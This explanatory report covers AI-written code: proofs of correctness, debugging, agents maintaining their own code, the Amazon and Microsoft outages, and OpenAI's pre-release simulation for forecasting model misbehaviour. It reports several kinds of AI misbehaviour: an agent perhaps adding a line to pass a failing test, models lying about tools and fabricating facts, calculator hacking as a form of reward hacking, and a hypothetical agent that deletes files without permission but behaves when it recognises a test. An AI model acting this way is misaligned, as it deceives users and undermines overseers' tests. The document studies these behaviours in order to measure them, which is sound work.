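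Serbanuta and colleagues work for Asymptotic, a company that verifies code for customers. They started from specifications that experts had already checked, but translating them could have introduced errors. Tests confirmed 658 of the 1,007 translated specifications, and an agent reviewed most of the rest, but only 40 of the 178 in two groups. The reviews found no errors. The experiment doesn't show how well current models write specifications from a plain description, which GPT-5.5 managed a little more than half the time.

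### Programs that pass with weak specifications

A high verification rate can mean little when the specification requires almost nothing. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier method in which a model writes Dafny code that a compiler turns into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for a set of short Python problems. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny checked things like whether they would finish, and not whether they returned the right answer. Most of the code was correct, but the evidence for that came from the problems' basic tests, which 92.6% of all attempts passed, rather than from the proofs.

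Vempaty and colleagues also report that only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification. This figure is less informative, because a postcondition written directly into the program can be good too.

Their own system requires such a reference for every component it verifies. Even so, hidden tests found failures in 124 of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs (11%) on one benchmark and 229 of 1,545 (15%) on VeriContest problems. Some of these failures may come from translation or from the tests. Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 also had specifications that passed the benchmark's checks. In the other 59%, the code worked and the proof was valid, but the model's specification didn't match the problem's requirements.

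People write weak specifications too. Experts reviewed the specifications in VeriContest, but Xie and colleagues later ran the postconditions automatically on deliberately wrong outputs and found 60 specifications that accepted wrong answers. One, for a problem that asks where a number first and last appears in a list, accepted positions −9 and −8. The same check would catch the sorting specification, which accepts an empty list as the result of sorting 30, 10, 20.

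### Larger systems built by agents

Before AI, large proofs took years. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying the CompCert compiler took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, and verifying the core of the seL4 operating system took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

Agents have since produced much longer proofs. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6* (2026) describes a proof about xv6, a small operating system used for teaching, that reaches down to the processor. Many copies of Claude Code worked on the proof in parallel, and it is 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Line counts don't measure difficulty, and a shorter proof would be better because checking takes time after every change.

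The xv6 project also shows that people needn't vet every specification. Agents wrote the specifications for individual functions, and conflicts between them make the proof of the overall theorem fail. In the shop, an invoice function might rely on `Sort` to keep every price. If `Sort`'s specification guaranteed only an ordered list, nobody could prove the invoice function correct, and the failed proof would expose the gap. No further proof depends on the overall theorem, so its gaps wouldn't be exposed this way, and people still have to read it carefully.

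Some of these projects relied heavily on earlier human work. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), Paraskevopoulou describes guiding Claude Opus 4.6 through a proof of about 6,000 lines in 94.5 hours without writing any of it herself, but the model adapted a related proof that had taken human experts several months. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reports that models translated 97% of the 1,276 formal statements in a textbook, with proof that each translation matched the original, and concludes that verified software can scale without extra human oversight. That conclusion fits translation well, because the original defines what is correct, but it doesn't carry over to new features, which have no original to match.

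### Whether proof can become ordinary

In *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, Kleppmann (2025) gives three reasons for his forecast: models will make proofs far cheaper, people could use proved code without reviewing it by hand, and proof checkers reject invalid proofs, even plausible ones. Benchmark results since then support the first and third reasons for small programs. ImperialViolet's experience also fits the forecast, since several models proved detailed properties of part of a file decompressor in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. On seL4, by comparison, engineers had spent about ten times as long on proof as on design and programming.

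The second reason is weaker, because somebody has to review the specification instead of the code. In VeriContest the typical specification is nearly as long as the program. If a model writes both, the specification can contain the same misreading as the code, just as a test can. Even experts can struggle to write down what existing software should do. Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains, has no formal specification apart from its compiler. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes an attempt to write one. Its creators still expect it to contain many errors and invite people to look for them.

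A proof also doesn't rule out bugs in the unproved code around it. Ten agents built lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. Two functions that left the file unchanged would also satisfy that theorem, so tests and other proofs are still needed. For *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, another agent tried to break lean-zip with more than 105 million generated inputs. It found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but it did find a crash in the unverified part that reads archives and a memory fault in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. The result is impressive for the proved code, but an attacker can target the unproved code instead. Proofs that extend down to the processor, as in xv6, still assume that the real chip matches its description.

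Most specifications leave out speed and memory as well. A program that tries every possible order until it finds the right one would still meet the two postconditions for sorting. For 20 prices, there are about 2.4 quintillion orders, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 77 years. VeriContest checks speed with an ordinary test, a one-second time limit. ImperialViolet's decompressor ran ten times slower than the standard one, and the crash in lean-zip happened because the memory requirement recorded in a tiny file was more than the computer had. Engineers can prove limits on time and memory, but how well the shop's site runs during a sale depends on its network, its servers and how many customers turn up, so load tests and monitoring are more practical for that.

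Some requirements have no formal version that people would agree on. The shop can specify that a refund equals the amount paid, but not that the returns page is easy to understand. How much effort proof takes on a large, changing code base is also still largely unknown. Serbanuta and colleagues don't yet know how far their results carry over to customers' code, where somebody has to write the specifications from scratch. ImperialViolet warns that the effort may grow too fast for models to keep up. Each time the shop changes its discount rules, somebody must revise the specification, and an agent may have to redo proofs in every part that depends on it. For now, proof looks most worthwhile for stable components with short specifications, such as compression, cryptography and the arithmetic of refunds.

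## Debugging and maintaining code that nobody on the team wrote

Most code goes into production without a proof that it is correct, and tests and reviewers miss some of its defects. Someone then has to *debug* it, which means tracing a failure to its cause and removing that cause. Programmers often start by asking whoever wrote the code. If an agent wrote it and a maintainer only skimmed it, there is nobody to ask, and the next agent to open the file usually starts with no memory of the earlier work. Companies have long had this problem with old code whose authors have left, but with code written by agents it can arise on the day the code is merged.

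### The steps of debugging

Suppose a few students a day complain that the shop charged them full price even though they entered the code STUDENT10. The shop's `discount` function looks up codes in a table and returns zero for any it doesn't find.

A programmer first tries to find circumstances that reliably reproduce the failure. For example, she finds that a discount code works on her laptop but not on her phone, because the phone's keyboard adds a space after the word. She didn't need the program's author to find this, although the author might have thought of phones sooner.

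Failures that occur only occasionally are much harder to reproduce. Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, faced this problem when they built Live-kBench, a benchmark of crashes in the *kernel*, the core of the Linux operating system. They allowed five attempts to reproduce each crash and tested each attempted repair 25 times. A crash that occurs in one run out of ten has only a 41% chance of appearing in five runs. Even if the repair does nothing, there is a 7% chance of the crash not appearing in 25 runs.

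The programmer then narrows down where the fault is. She can print the discount code at several points between the phone and the discount table. She can also search the project's history. If the discount worked a month ago and the project has had 1,000 commits since, she tests the middle version to learn which half contains the change that broke it. Repeating this about ten times will find the commit. This takes no knowledge of the codebase, so an agent can do it unattended, but the search identifies only the commit, not the faulty line. If the fault came in with Bun's port to Rust, the search could lead to a merged change of a million lines.

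Now she can form a hypothesis and test it. If the extra space makes the lookup fail, these two calls should give different answers, and they do:

```python
discount("STUDENT10")     # returns 10
discount("STUDENT10 ")    # returns 0
```

This explains the complaints, but not why the function returns zero for unknown codes. An agent may have added that line to get past a failing test, or another page may depend on it, and the line would look the same in both cases. An author can often say which it was, and this knowledge is probably the biggest loss when nobody on the team wrote the code. The log of the agent's session may contain the reason, if the agent had one and the team kept the log.

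Not knowing why the line was written matters most when she chooses a repair. She could delete the space before the lookup, or she could make the function stop with an error on an unknown code, which would have exposed the problem on the first day. But if the gift-card page sends an empty code and relies on getting zero back, the stricter function will break the page. A programmer who doesn't know what a line is for has good reason to make the smallest change that stops the complaints, even if it leaves the underlying problem in place.

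Agents' repairs in Live-kBench may have the same weakness. The benchmark's first edition contains 534 crashes found by fuzzing. Three agents that could test their patches on a real kernel stopped 74% of the crashes at the first attempt, but only about 20% of their patches matched the kernel developers' repair. This standard was strict, because a language model had to judge that the two patches had the same structure and logic. Some of the other patches are probably good repairs that work differently, but Huang and colleagues warn that many possible patches stop a crash and break something else. The agents' patches matched more often for bugs that developers had fixed before the model's training data ended, so memorization may explain part of the agents' success.

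Finally, the programmer checks for regressions. She adds a test for a code with a space after it and runs the whole suite. When nobody remembers what depends on the old behaviour, the tests may be the only record. If nobody wrote a test for gift cards, the suite will pass and the gift-card page will fail in production.

Agents can usually fix a bug that someone has described well, so the work left for people is mostly reproducing failures, explaining them and knowing what the code was meant to do.

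### What programmers learn when AI does the work

People need practice to do those things. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised experiment to test whether AI help interferes with that practice. Their 52 participants had to learn Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two exercises: a timer that prints every second while other functions run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Half could use a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write the whole solution on request.

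Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on the library without AI. It tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts. It didn't include writing code, because small syntax errors would have lowered scores even though they are easy to fix with a web search.

The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score, though press reports call it "17% lower". If AI made no difference, a gap this large would appear in only about one in a hundred such experiments. The AI group wasn't reliably faster, partly because some people spent more than 30% of their time writing questions to the assistant.

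*AI Coding Assistants May Hinder Skill Development* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's account of the study, reports that the gap between people with and without AI was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin suggest, plausibly, that this is because the people without AI ran into errors and had to resolve them on their own, which is what the debugging questions tested.

How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the AI group into six patterns of use. Average scores ranged from 65% to 86% in the three patterns where people asked for explanations or otherwise stayed involved, and from 24% to 39% in the other three. InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026) contrasts people who asked conceptual questions with people who had the assistant write their code. But with 26 people in the group, each pattern had only about four on average,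 and nobody assigned them to a pattern, so those who cared more about learning may have asked more questions.

The experiment also can't show whether the gap would last, because the quiz followed a single short session. The quiz tested knowledge of a library, not the ability to debug an agent's code in a large project. The assistant ran a model from 2024 and answered questions in a chat window. A current agent can do the whole job, which leaves a person even less to work out, so the loss could be larger today. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although InfoQ calls them junior engineers. Anthropic, which supported the research, sells a coding assistant, so it had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the harm.

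*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), a qualitative study of junior programmers, suggests that something similar happens at work. Most participants thought they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and by trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement things, though they still asked about project conventions, business rules and architecture. One such question is whether an unknown discount code should count as zero, which a senior colleague can answer only if someone at the shop made that decision deliberately.

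### Agents that build on their own code

Agents increasingly do the maintenance too. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Amazon researchers Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested how well agents maintain code over many changes. They used the histories of 140 Python projects to build 280 chains, each of 20 consecutive requests. An agent received each request in a new conversation, along with the code left by the previous requests. It had no memory of those requests and wasn't told whether they had succeeded. Hidden tests checked the code after each request.

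Ten models completed an average of 95% of the requests when given one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most chains (67%) and Claude Opus 4.8 the fewest (39%). Much of the drop comes from the number of requests in a chain, since an agent that gets each of 20 independent requests right 95% of the time will get all 20 right only 36% of the time. The models' average was higher than 36% because a chain counted as complete if the final code passed every test, even if the agent had broken something and repaired it later. Without that allowance, the average was 39%.

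The arithmetic doesn't explain everything, because the agents completed only 66% to 84% of the individual requests in the chains, well below 95%. The table shows how often they completed a request, by the number of earlier requests still failing. The first row averages the ten models' rates.

| Model | No earlier failures | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 93% | 88% | 82% | 74% |
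| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97% | 94% | 92% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 78% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 84% | 76% | 67% |

After a single unnoticed mistake, agents' average failure rate on the next request rose from 6.5% to 11.7%. Part of this could be because mistakes cluster where the work is hard, but the mistakes themselves cause much of the increase. When Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same later requests on the human developers' code, the agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often than on code with an unnoticed mistake.

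When code had passed the hidden tests, success on the next request was on average about one point lower if an agent had written the code than if people had. Patel, Hou and colleagues had found larger drops, but with older models and different tasks, so the disadvantage of agent code may have shrunk, or it may depend on the work. Both studies compared only code that had passed tests, and in the chains, code that hadn't passed was the larger problem.

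Agents rarely found these mistakes later. Without a warning, they repaired 8% to 30% of newly failing tests by the next request, depending on the model. When asked whether finished code worked, the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and the GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The wrong code in this test came from agents that had submitted it as finished, often after running their own tests, so its faults were probably harder to spot than most.

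After each failed request, Cuadron and Gupta told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance at a repair. This raised chain completion from 51% to 59%, but the repairs broke something that had worked in another 3% to 9% of chains. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as rejecting the work three times without details. For the shop, "a student who paid 90 euros got 100 back" is therefore a far better message than "refunds are wrong", but even the second is worth sending. Mistaken complaints did little harm. When the researchers rejected correct work at random, about 98% of the needless repairs left it working.

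### Whether a memory of earlier work helps

Teams could keep the agent's earlier conversations, so that at least the agent has a record of why the code is as it is. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 chains of related bugs, nearly all three bugs long, from 54 Python projects. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, tried to fix the bugs in each chain in order.

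The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each repair started from the developers' earlier repairs, and 36.5% when it started from their own. Giving them the full record of their previous conversations raised the lower figure only to 36.9%. GPT-5.5 was the only model that clearly benefited, going from 42.2% to 46.8%. A transcript can be a poor record of reasons because it includes every dead end. A short note on why a line exists might help more, though no record could have undone the faulty edits already in the code.

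The agents did about equally well on the first bug in both conditions, as expected, since they started from the same code. GPT-5.5 fixed 75.9% of third bugs when it built on the developers' repairs, but 28.2% when it built on its own. Yet the share of chains in which an agent fixed every bug fell only from 20% to 17% when agents built on their own repairs. Agents that got the early repairs right seem to have handled later bugs nearly as well as if they had built on the developers' repairs. BOBA likewise found that unnoticed mistakes matter more than who wrote the code.

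The fall in ChainSWE is partly unfair to the agents. In about nine in ten of the later failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to a particular file, the agent had changed too little. In a chain from MONAI, a library for medical imaging, the developers' repair changed five files, but the bug report named only two. The agent edited those two, and a later test failed because it needed the other changes. Reviewers normally want an agent to change only what it was asked to. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes could not have inferred what a later test would require.

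They also attribute 48% of the failures on later bugs to accumulated mistakes, because the agents fixed those bugs when starting from the developers' code. That share is probably too high, because an agent that fixes a bug 60% of the time will often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next even when the code is the same.

### Regressions and declining design

Agents often break working features when they update code. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took 100 stretches of real project history, each covering 233 days and 71 commits on average, and tested 20 models on bringing the old version up to the new one. One agent turned failing tests into at most five requirements, a second changed the code, and they repeated this for up to 20 rounds. Most models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had passed. Only two models, both versions of Claude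 Opus, managed more than half.

Even infrequent mistakes can produce a low score on this measure. If each round had a 7% chance of a regression, only about 23% of 20-round tasks would be free of them. The models are also from early 2026 or before. In BOBA, which has different tasks, the newer models broke something in 23% to 43% of attempts. SWE-CI has since grown to 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026). In a related benchmark, *SWE-Chain* (2026), agents upgrade software packages through 12 chains of successive releases, and nine configurations resolved 44.8% on average.

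All of these benchmarks begin with a design that people made. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents start from nothing and build on their own earlier designs. Its 36 problems have 196 stages in total, and the agents saw a description of each stage but no tests. In one problem, an agent first writes a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic corrections, then three more languages. An agent that ties the first version closely to Python has to rewrite much of it.

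None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of stages. This standard is strict because each stage includes the tests from all earlier ones, so one early mistake can cause failures at every later stage. GPT-5.5 passed all of the new tests at 28.1% of stages, and all of the tests of the main features, which leave out unusual inputs and error handling, at 66.8%. No human programmers attempted the same problems, so it isn't clear how low these scores are by human standards.

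Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the design changed. One measure, *structural erosion*, uses a function's complexity, roughly the number of separate paths through it:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose the shop's checkout function has a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, which gives it a mass of 120. Ten small functions, each with a complexity of 2 and nine lines, have a mass of 6 each, or 60 together. Erosion is then 120 ÷ 180, or 67%. The figure rises if an agent keeps adding discount rules inside the checkout function, and falls if it puts them in small functions of their own.

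Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated code rose in 75.5%. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as wordy as the code in 473 human-written Python projects. Prompts that asked for better design produced cleaner code at first, but the code then declined at the same rate, and correctness fell by 2.3 points. A large, tangled function makes every debugging step after reproducing the fault harder, because the fault could be in more places and a repair could break more code.

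### Why repairs lag behind discoveries

Models now find faults faster than people can deal with them. The clearest case is Mythos Preview, which found ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. To close each one, someone must confirm the report and write, test and release a patch, and then users have to install it. If we assume that confirming and patching takes four hours per report, ten thousand reports would take one maintainer about 20 working years, and a hard case could take weeks.

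Agents can do part of this work. Fuzzers have reported more than 6,000 crashes in the Linux kernel, and Huang and colleagues estimate that compiling and testing one patch takes at least 30 minutes. Testing one patch for each crash would therefore take at least 3,000 hours, but many computers can share the job. Judging the patches is harder to divide. At the rates in Live-kBench, a hundred agent patches would include about 74 that stop the crash and 20 that closely match what kernel developers would do. A maintainer would have to read the rest to find out which are sound.

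Delay is also more dangerous for security flaws than for ordinary bugs, because attackers can use a published patch to find the hole it fixes. Anyone who hasn't installed the patch is then easier to attack than before. The share of reported vulnerabilities that users are protected against would therefore be a much better measure of progress than the number a model has found.

### Amazon's outages and the question of cause

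Amazon's retail site had four severe incidents in a single week in March 2026. In the worst, shoppers couldn't check out, open their accounts or see prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the conflicting accounts of what went wrong.

The Financial Times saw two versions of a document that Amazon staff had prepared for a meeting about the incidents. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of the previous year. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that case, it said, an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

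Both accounts could be accurate. The document covered several months, while Amazon may have been counting only the latest incidents. A change that an engineer types after asking an agent for advice is AI-assisted without being AI-written. Staff may have deleted the claim because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell which without the records of each incident.

Accounts of what Amazon did next also differ. The company denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. CNBC, which obtained internal documents, reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shopping site's infrastructure, told staff that safeguards for generative AI weren't fully established. He promised "controlled friction", or extra checks, for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon apparently doesn't dispute these broader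 checks, since Roytburg reports no denial of them.

Even the incident that Amazon connects with AI has several possible causes. Somebody left the wiki out of date, an AI agent relied on it, an engineer followed the agent's advice without checking, and the release process let the change through. The outage might not have happened if any one of these had gone differently, so a report could honestly blame the AI or the engineer, and counts of "AI-caused" outages will depend heavily on who writes the reports.

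Outdated wikis are also a common problem in maintenance. Teams document why a system works as it does so they don't have to rely on memory, but the record is useful only if somebody updates it. An experienced engineer may know which pages to distrust, but an agent lacks that experience and can recognize an error only if there is evidence of it in the page or the code.

### Microsoft's outage without AI

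Conventional engineering also misses latent defects. On 12 November 2026, most users lost access to Exchange Online, the email service behind Outlook. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes and disrupted hospitals, courts and government offices, according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). Microsoft said the next day that the cause was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", in a statement reprinted in NDTV Profit's *'Recovery Is Underway'* (2026). Its later report also ruled out the use of AI tools, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

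The company traced the failure to a bug in an earlier fix to its gateway servers, which pass users' requests on to services such as email. It had begun installing the fix in July, and the servers ran for more than three months without trouble. Load tests had not exposed the bug because they used older machines with fewer processor cores than the live servers, and a different mix of traffic.

Those conditions occurred on 12 November. An automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's meeting and chat service, onto gateways that also handled email. About 14% of capacity was offline, and North America was approaching its busiest hours. The bug made newer servers use up their processing capacity and memory until they stopped responding. The system then sent their traffic to the remaining servers, which also overloaded. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in North America were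 unresponsive.

Three hours into the outage, engineers worked out that the trouble was a shortage of working servers and not a spike in traffic. Rolling back the code wasn't enough. Staff had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the patch, restart it again and return it to use. They did this in batches so that the recovering servers wouldn't be overwhelmed.

Outsiders have only Microsoft's word that no AI tools were involved, and Microsoft sells such tools. If the company is right, the case shows that a defect can pass ordinary tests, stay hidden for months and then cause enormous damage even when no agent was involved. It can't show whether agents make such failures more or less common. That would require knowing how many changes Microsoft makes with and without agents, and how many of each fail.

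Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) lists Microsoft's planned remedies, which are mostly meant to contain the next failure. The company intends to divide its gateway capacity into separate parts, shrink the zones that can fail together, and change how traffic moves when servers go down. These measures should help whether a person or a model introduces the next hidden defect.

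## Predicting a model's behaviour before release

AI developers want to know how often a model will lie to users or help with a crime once millions of people are talking to it, but the prompts in most pre-release evaluations look little like what those people type. Similarly, Microsoft's load tests missed a gateway bug because the test machines and the mix of traffic differed from those in production.

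### Why test prompts are a poor guide to frequency

Testers write prompts by hand, generate them with another model, or collect real conversations in which an earlier model did badly. These prompts show how a model handles hard cases, but only those somebody thought of. When an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI had not run the tests that would have revealed the problem, according to *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, whose author once led the company's testing for dangerous capabilities.

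Hard prompts also produce far more failures than ordinary use does. One of OpenAI's regular safety tests, Challenging Prompts, consists of real conversations that went wrong with earlier models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, compares the test's results with those from production. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content in 16.9% of its answers to the hard prompts, about 1,200 times the rate of 0.0137% in its ordinary replies.

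That ratio varies widely, so OpenAI cannot simply divide by it. GPT-5.4 gave no disallowed answers to the hard prompts about non-violent crime, but gave 11.4 per 100,000 replies in production. Extremist content was 5.6 times as common in production with GPT-5.4 as with GPT-5.2, although neither model produced any in response to the hard prompts.

Evaluation awareness can distort the results further. Suppose a coding agent deletes files without permission in 2% of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will measure a rate of 0.2%.

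### Failures too rare for a test

Even a perfectly realistic test can be too small. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations, and the conversations are independent, then in a test of *N* conversations:

chance of seeing no failure = (1 − p)^N

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations and testers run 1 million, the probability that they miss it is (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000, or about 90%.

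To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, testers need a test large enough to bring (1 − p)^N down to 0.05. When *p* is small, (1 − p)^N is very close to e^(−pN), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so *pN* has to be about 3:

conversations needed ≈ 3 ÷ p

| Failure rate | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Chance that a test of 1 million misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Practically none |
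| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 37% |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 90% |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 99% |

Testers also learn little about how common a failure is from seeing it once. If they see it once in a million conversations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 40 million to 1 in 180,000. They need to see it about 100 times to estimate the rate to within 20%.

### Replaying real conversations

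In June 2026 OpenAI described a way to make tests more realistic, called *deployment simulation*. Suppose the online shop wants to replace the model behind its customer-service chatbot. The method has five steps:

1. **Sample openings.** The shop picks recent conversations with the old model at random. It keeps each one up to some customer message, such as "Has my refund gone through?", and deletes everything after that.
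2. **Regenerate the reply.** The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close to production as the shop can manage.
3. **Audit.** An automated system reads the new replies and looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Freeze the measures and predict.** For each kind of misbehaviour, the shop fixes the instructions of a *grader*, a model that labels replies. If the grader finds that the new model falsely claims to have looked up the order in 200 of 100,000 replies, the forecast is 200 per 100,000.
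5. **Compare after release.** The same graders label real conversations with the new model, which shows how good the forecast was.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing details that could identify users. They came from four releases, the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason at length before they answer. The team tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content or unsafe conversation, such as harassment, and the other nine mostly concerned dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task.

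Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the real outcomes. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted. It publicly registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

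### How good the forecasts were

A developer deciding whether to release a model may mainly want to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. In 13 cases, the rate of some type of disallowed content in production changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), and the Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

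The two methods disagreed in five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right every time. But three of the five concerned extremism, where the hard prompts scored zero for every model and so couldn't predict the direction of a change. For smaller changes, neither method was much better than chance. The simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the hard prompts in 9.

Forecasting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Forecasts generally fell within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate. Predicted and real rates correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but a forecast that merely copied the previous model's rates would probably do so too, because rates differ so much between behaviours. In production,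 GPT-5.4 invented facts about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content.

Williams and colleagues therefore also compared their forecasts with the assumption that nothing would change. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
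| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real outcome. If a forecast gives a rate *p*, and the grader flags *K* of *N* real replies, then:

score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

Lower scores are better, and the scoring heavily penalises calling something very rare when it isn't. The simulation scored better than the no-change assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but slightly worse on average. The team's registered statistical test gave no evidence that the simulation was better (p = 0.66). The overall result depended heavily on a few categories, because the simulation's gain on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

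OpenAI's own summary concentrates on the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation came closer to the actual rate than an assumption of no change in eight of these, but in only three of the other nine. Concentrating on the large changes favours the simulation, because an assumption of no change is bound to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every such category. Nobody knows before the release which categories will change that much.

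Still, the no-change assumption can never give a developer advance warning of a problem. The simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple, and it did. A developer with that forecast before a release can look for the cause while people are still using the old model.

### The miss on calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web-browsing tool for arithmetic while behaving as though it were looking something up. OpenAI calls this *calculator hacking*. It is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model learns during training to earn rewards in a way its developer didn't intend.

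When Williams and colleagues later simulated the release of GPT-5.1, their audit found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have learned of it in advance. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. The team assumed that the audit would detect any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. Even if that is right, the result rules out only new behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies. At 10 million replies a day, a behaviour just below that limit would occur almost 300 times daily.

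Finding calculator hacking was easier than predicting its rate. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, down from 11.0 for GPT-5.2. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A forecast of no change from GPT-5.2 would have been too low by a factor of only about three.

The prediction error could have come from a change in what users asked or from a difference between the simulation and production. To separate the two, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 in simulation on openings from its own real conversations, so any gap between those results and production had to come from the simulation. That gap appeared to explain most of the error. The researchers suspect that the simulation generated replies with different software from that used in production, and they say they have since fixed this. Without differences between the simulation and production, the largest error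 in any of the 20 categories would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Misbehaviour rates also drift after a release. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it did from one model to the next. Some of this drift may come from the changes OpenAI makes to its products between releases, such as rewriting a model's standing instructions. Williams and colleagues think using only the most recent conversations would probably improve the forecasts.

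### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has since used versions of the method for other models and published results in *system cards*, the safety reports that accompany its releases. In April 2026, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method "still experimental" and warned that its estimates sometimes had significant biases. Three months later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that estimates were off by a median factor of 1.2. This figure comes from simulating GPT-5.5 on its own past traffic, so it measures how faithful the simulation is, not how well the method forecasts a new model's behaviour.

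The GPT-5.6 forecasts compare a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol with one of GPT-5.5, so that any bias common to both cancels out. They predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that disallowed responses about mental health would fall by roughly 40%. OpenAI treated a change as real if it had less than a 10% chance of arising from noise, without adjusting for the number of categories. In ten categories with no real changes, this rule would produce about one false alarm on average.

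OpenAI could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much. This is a serious gap, since that check is the last step of the method and shows whether the other steps worked. The harassment estimate was 56 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 in April and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the measurement. OpenAI promises to prioritize such checks in future system cards.

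### Graders, gaps in the data and new uses

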